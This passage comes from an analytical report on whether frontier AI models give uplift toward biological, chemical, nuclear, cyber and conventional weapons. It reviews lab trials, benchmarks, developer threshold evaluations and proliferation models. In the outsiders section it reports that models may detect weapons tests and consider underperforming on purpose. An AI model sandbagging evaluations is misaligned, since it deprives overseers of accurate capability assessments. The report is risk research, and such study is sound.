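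So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The odds of success in the internet group were 5 to 71. If AI had doubled them to 10 to 71, about 12% of the AI group would have finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such a doubling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, greatly underestimating how hard the work would be for novices.

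The researchers later fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 25% of novices would succeed without AI, the estimate implies that about 36% would succeed with it, though anything from 19% to 66% would be plausible. The estimated probability that AI helps was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it agrees with another pattern in the data. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the group without AI had got that far.

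The details complicate the usual view that a model supplies the information and the novice lacks the practical skill. Far more novices managed to grow cells than the researchers had expected, and those with AI did so about six days sooner. This task had seemed to depend most on tacit knowledge, because a beginner has to keep the cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. Assembling DNA depended more on getting the right information, and there the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies. Better models or specialised software might well avoid such mistakes. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that already make fewer errors in sequence analysis.

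The participants also had trouble getting good help from the models. Those who used the models more were no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a flask.

This trial doesn't show how much today's models would help the same people. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and much stronger models have appeared since. The trial also provides little evidence about a trained team, whose members would know what to ask and would recognise many of the wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may be why other studies have found AI useful to experienced scientists.

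The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one working process. It is somewhat reassuring about isolated novices in 2025 that participants failed to complete even these tasks. But they worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could study the tasks only during sessions, whereas someone determined to build a weapon could keep trying for years.

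### The case that models already convey tacit knowledge

Written tests gave a very different impression of the same generation of models. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, such as why a procedure has failed. According to Time, virologists with doctorates scored 22.1% on average in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Götting and colleagues, who developed the test, reported that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models and found that the best score on the test's text-only questions more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released by April 2025.

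These results are good evidence that written sources contain much of what virologists know about troubleshooting, or enough for a model to infer it. They are weaker evidence that someone could use that knowledge to make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on the test, explains that the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material and measure relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a whole misuse project. The report also used only the text questions, whereas 172 of the 279 questions in the full test require images.

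The novices in the laboratory trial had access to o3. Hong and colleagues think the gap between o3's test score and the novices' results arises partly because experts write the test questions. Experts include the right technical terms and the relevant observations, but a novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that concern about tacit knowledge, or skills that people can't easily put into words, has made safety assessments too optimistic. In the abstract of an earlier version, they call it a mistake to assume that developing biological weapons requires such knowledge. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive,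 and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses. From such cases they identify what a person needs to complete a technical project, and argue that a model can describe it in words.

They then asked three models from 2024 for help with a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude from this that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

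The argument about tacit knowledge is stronger than that conclusion suggests. People often do call a skill tacit when nobody has tried very hard to explain it, and the cell-growing results support Brent and McKelvey on this point. But an expert who finds a set of instructions accurate has not shown that a beginner could follow them. Nearly all of Hong's novices failed to finish a related series of tasks, even with newer models and a supplied laboratory. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person working from explicit knowledge can succeed, but it can't show how often others fail, because failed attempts rarely become case studies.

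Other researchers also expect this barrier to fall. Harvard's Belfer Center says one of the most immediate risks of AI in biology is that models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain. Experts at a January 2026 discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that laboratory work's reliance on tacit knowledge makes models harder to test rigorously, and that testing was already falling behind model development.

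### Machines with skilled hands

A model could send instructions to a machine instead of teaching a person to do the work. Some companies run cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments online and automated equipment carries them out. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, describes AI-enabled tools as part of increasingly automated biological work.

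Dennis's history of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA, shows how a machine can replace a skill. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and today's users need only learn to operate it. Some of what counted as tacit knowledge when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote may also have been built into equipment since then.

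Bajema and Zarka agree that cloud laboratories and automated equipment lower some barriers, but say that safety requirements and the variability of living things limit the effect, and that automation is less advanced in chemistry than in biology. Automation also requires new skills. Someone has to prepare the samples, notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment, and work out whether a bad result came from the design or the equipment.

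Whether a skill is automated depends largely on whether anyone will pay for the machine. PCR was useful to thousands of laboratories, so there was a market for a device that anyone could use. Medicine and industry have similar reasons to automate cell growth, DNA assembly and chemical production. Equipment that turns a dangerous material into a working weapon has hardly any civilian market, so that work will probably depend on skilled people for longer, unless a government pays to automate it.

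## What tests of frontier models show about weapons knowledge

Hong's laboratory trial took eight weeks, and the models it tested were already old when the results appeared. Developers need results before they release a model, so in most of their tests experts or computer programs score the model's output without any laboratory work. Developers publish many of their results on chemical and biological weapons but very little on nuclear weapons.

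### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 defines the two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, that the company uses to classify its models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind, from design to use.

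OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similar levels. A model rated High could give novices meaningful help with known threats, while one rated Critical could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It called this a precaution and did the same for GPT-5 a month later.

The novel-weapons threshold is the nearest public proxy for whether a model can work out weapons technology on its own. A model can help with a known weapon by retrieving and combining what people have already written, but no text describes a weapon that nobody has developed, so helping to develop one must involve some new work.

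CB-2 only loosely matches the ability to derive new principles, though. A new weapon could be a variation on an old one that works by the same principle, and a model might produce it by assembly or design search. CB-2 also covers testing, production and use, so a model could derive a new principle and still fall short of the threshold because it couldn't help with those stages. A finding that a model is below CB-2 therefore doesn't show that it can't derive principles.

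### What each kind of test can detect

The simplest tests are sets of questions written by experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Some virologist already knows the answer to each question, so a model can score well just by retrieving and assembling known information, and a high score can't show that it derived the answers itself. The test may also no longer distinguish between the strongest models, since the earlier Mythos Preview scored 0.57.

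Longer tasks require a model to plan a whole process, and graders compare the plan with a list of expected steps. These tasks test assembly better because the model has to fit many pieces of information together. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two such tasks in virology, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Two older models had scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the first task. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps on the graders' list, and doubts that the model is less capable. This kind of grading could also penalise a model for finding a new method that skips an expected step.

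In red-teaming, experts question the model freely and judge its answers. In principle, this can detect when a model has worked out an idea itself, because a specialist may recognise that the idea is not in the literature. But specialists have not read everything, and their questions can give the model part of the answer.

Anthropic ran these sessions and most of its other weapons tests on a version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Chemists rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, but said it struggled to go beyond the published literature on threats without specialised prompting. Across its human-run tests in both fields, Anthropic found that the model "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered genuinely new, which in this report's terms is strong assembly and weak derivation.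 When the model did go beyond the literature, participants needed their own expertise to separate the promising ideas from speculation.

The chemists also found that the model stated numbers with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them from neighbouring values or invented them, a problem the biscuit recipe also had. The only way to tell which was to recalculate the numbers independently.

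#### Tests on unpublished data

A test can rule out retrieval of the answer by using unpublished measurements. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave models a set of scored RNA sequences without revealing what the scores measured. The models had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones with the highest scores possible. This resembles working out a formula for lift from only a table of forces.

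Dyno marked the predictions by how well they put the sequences in order, using a measure called Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items, d is the difference between an item's predicted and true ranks, and Σ adds up the squares of these differences. A perfect order gives 1, and random guesses give about 0. Suppose a model ranks four loaves of bread by how much they will rise and swaps only the top two. Two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

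Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5 made eight attempts. On average, its designs scored above the 75th percentile of the human results, and one attempt beat the best human. Its predictions scored above the 90th percentile.

So the model can find patterns in data it has never seen, about as well as very good specialists can. This is part of derivation. But, as with the rocket designs, a good score doesn't require a correct explanation. A later result also suggests that prediction and design are rather separate skills. Anthropic (2026) reports in its online summaries of model evaluations that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of an RNA prediction test but struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

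#### Comparisons with specialists

The result that worried Anthropic most in June came from an exercise with a harmless purpose, protecting rice from a hypothetical fungus that resisted a type of treatment. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant diseases, each worked with someone skilled at using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to devise a plan. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

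Anthropic calls this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation, and takes it to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but six teams are very few. If all six were equally good and chance alone decided their order, the probability that non-specialists would take the top two places is

3/6 × 2/5 = 20%

Every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The figure of 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not a measured time.

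In a chemistry trial run by Anthropic, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better. Their plans were plausible on paper but involved unvalidated physics and problems of scale that the model could not solve.

Exercises like these measure uplift without separating out any contribution from derivation. A team may do well because the model produced a new idea, read 200 papers in an afternoon, or caught a mistake. To tell these apart, someone would have to use the transcripts to trace where each important idea came from.

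### Results from 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with known weapons (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). As a precaution, it also treats Mythos 5 as if it reaches CB-1, though it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model does.

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, probably speed up expert teams trying to develop a new biological weapon, and materially improve their chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. The main reasons against a CB-2 finding were that the model was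 poor at coming up with new ideas and that its strategic judgement was bad enough that it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them.

Three months later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In September it released Opus 5.5, which it treats as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic, expert red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to generate original ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

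Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In one exercise, teams worked on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the reports written with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. The 15 days can't be compared with the 72.5 days in June because the task was different. A team of phage experts wrote the best report, so specialist knowledge may have mattered more here than in the rice exercise.

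No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of ideas that are only minor variations on existing work. This matters for derivation because a model that can't recognise a new idea can't identify which of its many suggestions to pursue, and neither can a novice.

The same model seems much better at deriving results in physics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems about black holes during testing. (Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards.) One was a calculation that physicists abandoned in 2003 because it was too laborious, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the model finished it largely on its own.

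I would not call these results contradictory, but they do limit what the biology tests can tell anyone about other fields.

The physicists had already posed a precise question and the hard part was the calculation, whereas much of the difficulty in the biology exercises was deciding what to try. A weapons problem that someone has already reduced to a calculation may be more like the black hole problem than the phage problem.

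#### A threshold that moved

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in the spring of 2026 and calls the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, describes the older version as concerning help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new version, a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the whole process.

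The new wording is easier to test because it specifies something evaluators can look for. The new threshold also appears harder to reach. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would probably speed up expert teams and improve their chances. This seems fairly close to the older threshold, although the finding concerned well-resourced teams rather than moderately resourced ones. Comparing "not reached" findings across 2026 requires knowing which wording applied to each.

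Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants Anthropic to specify what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this way of testing will give advance warning when some model finally overcomes the weaknesses. His second point seems right to me

ntion alongside any finding of "not reached", because Anthropic itself expects better prompting and software to fix some of the faults its red-teamers found.

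### Nuclear weapons

A private company can't easily test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons design, because the people who could judge its answers can't discuss them. Anthropic therefore went to NNSA, the agency behind Aires Tide. In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The pilot later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

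The partnership's main public product is a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or harmless. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that NNSA supplied. In August 2025 Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. On invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

A test that produces no false alarms on harmless prompts is weaker evidence of a low false alarm rate if it used few prompts. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 prompts and a true rate of about 3%, that chance is still 5%. A 3% rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about, say, reactors or history homework.

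These figures measure how well the classifier recognises a subject, so they do not show whether the model behind it could work out a weapon principle.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, made a related objection in Wired in October 2025. She argued that if Anthropic had not trained the model on sensitive nuclear material, a failure to extract any would show only that the model lacked the data, not that NNSA's questions were thorough. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks.

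Khlaaf's objection is strong against treating the partnership as proof that current models are safe. In its reply, Anthropic defended building the classifier early but didn't address whether the tests were thorough. Neither argument settles whether a model could work out weapons knowledge on its own. A test that looks for leaked facts could miss the kind of reconstruction that Zhang and Henderson feared.

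Outsiders have tried simpler checks. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, ran informal trials in which AI models produced garbled designs. This is some evidence against the idea that anyone can get a working design on request. But developers train public models to refuse such requests, so a bad answer may reflect the safeguards as well as the model's limits. Many users, unlike Wellerstein, would also not know enough to recognise a garbled design.

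The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) reports on a year of workshops with nuclear security experts. The experts warned at the start that progress would be difficult without access to highly classified information. The workshops therefore left out weapon design and covered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities. The main worry in these areas was that a model might combine scattered public information about a facility and infer something that no single document reveals.

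The Forum concludes that AI is more likely to accelerate existing threats than to create new ones, and that a would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, while knowledge is a lesser one. The specialists surveyed by Bajema and Zarka held similar views, which is not surprising because the same Vienna centre was involved in both projects. The Forum's conclusion is not evidence about whether a model could derive a design.

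### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't see the questions, answers or scores from the nuclear tests. Chemical and biological testing is more open, but most of the evidence still comes from the company selling the model. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has redactions. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of what a model got right could help someone build a weapon.

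Three outside organisations, SecureBio, Deloitte and Dyno, helped to develop or run the tests of Mythos 5, which makes it harder for Anthropic to ignore a bad result. But Anthropic engages them and makes the final judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are expensive to repeat, and a reader can't reproduce an expert's impression that an idea was not new.

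Outsiders also cannot measure Fable 5.2's abilities on dangerous subjects simply by testing the public version. Help Net Security reports that when a request triggers the model's biology safeguards, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Such tests therefore mostly measure the safeguards and the older model.

Tests may also understate what a model can do, because a model that recognises a weapons test might hold back. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic found that the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

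Even full access wouldn't show whether the biological designs would work, because Anthropic can't test them in a laboratory. Its experts may have passed a design with a fatal flaw, or rejected a workable one because it was unfamiliar.

Companies can also have incentives to either understate or overstate a model's danger, since a finding of "not reached" makes the model easier to sell, while a reputation for dangerous power can attract customers and investors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people seeking dangerous weapons, as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning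 adds little to the test results, though it is consistent with them.

### Conventional arms

Tests for conventional military technology are much harder to find in these documents. The contents list of the Mythos 5 card includes evaluations for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, but none for whether the model can work out the principle behind, say, a new kind of radar or armour.

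One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. In practice, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 against this threshold using evidence from AI research. It found that the model could not replace Anthropic's researchers, and that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period.

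That finding has become harder to defend for newer models. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 also falls short. He cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Even if he is right, the result would not transfer easily to weapons, because AI researchers can get results from a computer experiment within hours, whereas a team working on armour has to make a plate and shoot at it.

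The closest evidence for conventional technology therefore comes from ordinary engineering. Simonds's small model learned to design rockets from a simulator, and Anthropic reports that its newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Both results concern design more than derivation, since the principles of rocketry and electronics are already well known. To test derivation properly, evaluators would need a working military technology that the model has never read about, and owners willing to let them check the model's answers against it. Armed forces may have such examples, but they have obvious reasons not to publish them.

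## Who would gain, and how proliferation would change

If a future model could work out the principle behind a weapon on request, how far this spread weapons would depend on what its users already had. A group with materials, a workshop and trained people might need only a workable design from the model to build a weapon. A group with none of those resources would still be unable to build one, even with a better plan.

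### Multiplying the steps

A simple way to compare such cases is to treat a weapons programme as a series of steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the overall chance is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose two programmes each have a 0.2 chance of producing a working design (all the numbers here are invented). After the design, the first has a 0.05 chance of getting the material, 0.1 of making the parts and 0.3 of avoiding discovery, so its chance of completing all three steps is 0.0015. The second has only two steps after the design, each with a 0.8 chance of success, so its chance of completing both is 0.64. An AI model then raises the chance of a working design to 0.9 in both programmes.

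| Programme | Other steps combined | Overall chance before | Overall chance with the model | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to build | 0.0015 | 0.0003 | 0.00135 | 0.00105 |
| Easy to build | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.576 | 0.448 |

AI makes success 4.5 times as likely in both cases, but the added chance of success is over 400 times larger in the second. A headline that gave only the ratio would omit this difference.

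The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to examine "bottleneck capabilities" most closely, meaning those that most directly determine whether a harm can happen. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a rough way to find them. Making a step with probability p certain multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/p, so perfect design help could improve the first programme's chances at most fivefold, whereas solving the material problem could improve them twentyfold.

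The steps are rarely independent. A team that can design a weapon unaided is probably also good at building things, while a team that needs a model for the design may be worse at everything else. In the second programme, suppose the 20% of teams that could manage the design alone have a 0.64 chance of completing the remaining steps, but the extra 70% that rely on the model have only a 0.1 chance. The model then raises the overall chance of success from 0.128 to 0.198, far short of the 0.576 expected if the steps were independent. But gains at several steps multiply, so a model that doubled the chance of success at each of three steps would raise the overall chance eightfold.

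The number of attempts matters too. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

For the hard programme, a hundred attempts give about a 3% chance that at least one succeeds without the model, and 12.6% with it. The model might also encourage more groups to try. If it raises the number of attempts from ten to a hundred, the chance rises from 0.3% to 12.6%. These figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all hundred groups need a material that none of them can get, the extra ninety attempts add almost nothing.

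### Where knowledge is most of the weapon

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum essay, argues that the weapons to worry about first are those limited mostly by expertise rather than materials, since AI can supply expertise. Multiplying the steps supports this, though real weapons don't fall into classes as neatly as the two invented programmes do.

#### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons resemble the first programme. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. The report also treats nuclear material as the main technological barrier, but several interviewees feared that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret uranium enrichment easier, for example by helping someone discover a new method.

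An AI that worked out a new enrichment method would be more serious than one that could design a bomb for people without fissile material, because that material is the hardest part to obtain. But the interviewees raised this as a worry and reported no experiment that tested it. A new enrichment method would also need laboratory tests and a plant, and the interviewees stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

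#### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons fall in between. Governments control them partly by monitoring sales of known ingredients, and the forum essay raises the concern that a model could find substances outside those controls. Someone would still have to make these substances, as with those on the drug-discovery software's list.

Biological weapons depend less on rare materials, so knowledge and practical skill make up more of the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, finds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. The novices in Hong's trial were probably limited most by their lack of laboratory skill, so a trained team might gain more from AI.

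#### Missiles and drones

A new idea for a long-range missile leaves most of the work undone, because the missile still needs engines, heat-resistant materials and flight tests. Small drones are easier to build because civilian suppliers already sell many of the parts.

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby. According to Shaw and colleagues, one base was 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border, and the drones reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. The attack didn't require a new weapon principle. The difficult parts were presumably the planning, the secrecy and getting the trucks into place.

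AI could matter more for the software that flies such drones. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that better navigation software would remove two of their main weaknesses, their reliance on human pilots and on satellite signals. Anyone with suitable drones could copy that software at almost no cost, so an advance in drone control might spread much faster than an advance in rocket engines.

#### Cyberweapons

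Knowing how to make a cyberweapon is nearly the same as having one. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, is text, so a model that writes a correct one has built it. The model can also test the exploit on a copy of that software, which gives it feedback that someone with only a weapon design on paper lacks.

AISI reports that models could manage only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 began completing expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported on its page *Open-weight models* that a freely downloadable model had turned published security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A fix gives strong clues about the flaw it repairs, so producing a working exploit from one looks more like assembly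 than derivation.

Attackers still have to find a vulnerable target and avoid detection. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than well-protected real ones. Defenders can also use models to find flaws before attackers do. But attempts cost little, so an attacker can keep trying despite a low chance of success each time, at least until someone notices the failures.

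### Who is short of knowledge?

Individuals usually lack materials, equipment, colleagues and money as well as knowledge. A model that derived a nuclear or missile principle would therefore change little for most of them. They could gain much more in cyberwarfare, where a computer is most of the equipment they need.

Some armed groups come closer to lacking only knowledge. *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had money and clearly wanted to kill many people, but its biological weapons failed and its chemical weapon was much less deadly than it could have been. The essay attributes this to a poor understanding of the materials.

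This is the best evidence that a lack of knowledge can be a barrier. The essay's further claim, that technical help would have made the cult's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal", is a guess. Like Hong's novices, the cult might not have known what to tell a model. Groups with that combination of money and intent are also rare, so we can't tell from one case how often a lack of knowledge is what stops them.

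Many states without nuclear weapons lack the intent to build them more than the knowledge. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the whole nuclear fuel cycle but have not built a weapon. A model that worked out the principle behind a weapon would remove little of what holds them back. A state that wants a weapon and has few scientists would learn more from the model, but it would probably lack the industry to use what it learned.

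Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. They reply that AI is a general-purpose commercial tool, so most states will already have people who can use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of military drone operations. Their answer seems good for software but weaker for enrichment, because few hobbyists have experience running centrifuges.

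States with advanced arsenals may gain the most new military technology from AI, even though they already have the most knowledge. They have the materials, trained staff and trusted simulators, as the Aires Tide laboratories do, so they could check and build what a model proposed. Allison and Herzog speculate that AI could help them develop fundamentally different warheads. Such gains would be vertical proliferation, and rivalry between major powers gives these states a reason to pursue them.

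### Hiding a programme against finding one

A state that already knows how to build a weapon might still use AI to hide the work. Allison and Herzog model this as a race between technologies that help a state conceal a nuclear programme and technologies that help inspectors and intelligence agencies find it. Their Relative Advantage Index is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is the ability to hide and D the ability to detect, t years after 2025. They start P at 20 and D at 50, because they think detectors currently have a clear lead. Hiding then improves along an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120:

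P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on the scenario. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot" case, governments invest early, and detection gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

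With ordinary detectors, the chance that an attempt stays hidden is

0.9 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × RAI))

Allison and Herzog assume that there is always some chance of discovery, so the chance of an attempt staying hidden never exceeds 90%. That chance changes very sharply with the balance between detection and hiding. It is about 2% if detection leads by 10 points and about 88% if hiding leads by 10 points.

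The last ingredient is the rate of attempts, which they set at 0.05 a year, or half a per cent for each of the ten advanced states. In some scenarios they add "opportunism", which raises the rate up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead. Adding up the undetected attempts over ten years gives these expected numbers:

| Growth of hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
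|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI (doubles in 36 months) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of undetected attempts is R, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R), or about 16% when R is 0.17 and 76% when R is 1.44. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection could contain the risk if AI grows moderately. If AI grows at the fastest rate, they think limiting the technology or reducing states' reasons to want a weapon would do more than better detection.

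#### How much the assumptions decide

Without opportunism, the number of undetected attempts is roughly proportional to the number of years in which hiding leads. Each such year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts, and the other years add almost nothing. Under limited AI with ordinary detection, hiding leads for the last 3.7 years of the decade, which gives 3.7 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17 attempts. Under transformative AI, it leads for 8.9 years, which gives 0.40. The moonshot delays that lead by only about four months, so it barely changes the total.

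The moonshot's success under limited AI depends on the calculation stopping after a decade. By the model's formulas, hiding would overtake even the improved detectors about four months later. Hiding eventually wins in every scenario because its ceiling is 120 and detection never rises above 82. This result depends on the numbers Allison and Herzog chose, and different limits could make detection win every time.

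The largest figure, 1.44, also depends on opportunism. Without it, there can be at most 0.45 undetected attempts in ten years. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the opportunism settings are based on plausibility rather than precedent, and that these settings strongly influence the results.

I am most doubtful about the seven-month doubling time. It comes from measured progress in some AI capabilities, and no one has shown that a state's ability to hide an enrichment plant would improve as fast. The plant would still need equipment, electricity and people. The assumed rate of attempts has some historical support, since two secret programmes that began after 1991 were discovered by 2024, or about 0.06 a year. But that count leaves out any programmes that remained hidden.

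The article also reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk under the fastest AI growth, which contradicts its own formula. In the formula, this change multiplies the risk by 0.85/0.90, a reduction of about 6%.

Allison and Herzog call the index a way to structure analysis, and it works better for that than for forecasting. It reasonably supports the view that detectors are more valuable if deployed early rather than late. It doesn't estimate how many states would get a weapon, because an undetected attempt can still fail at any other step.

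### How soon everyone gets the model

Who gains also depends on who can get a capable model without its safeguards. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability is therefore a rough measure of how long these controls can delay access.

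Estimates of that lag depend on which skills are measured. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares their success at cyber tasks.

| Source | Skill | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
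| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
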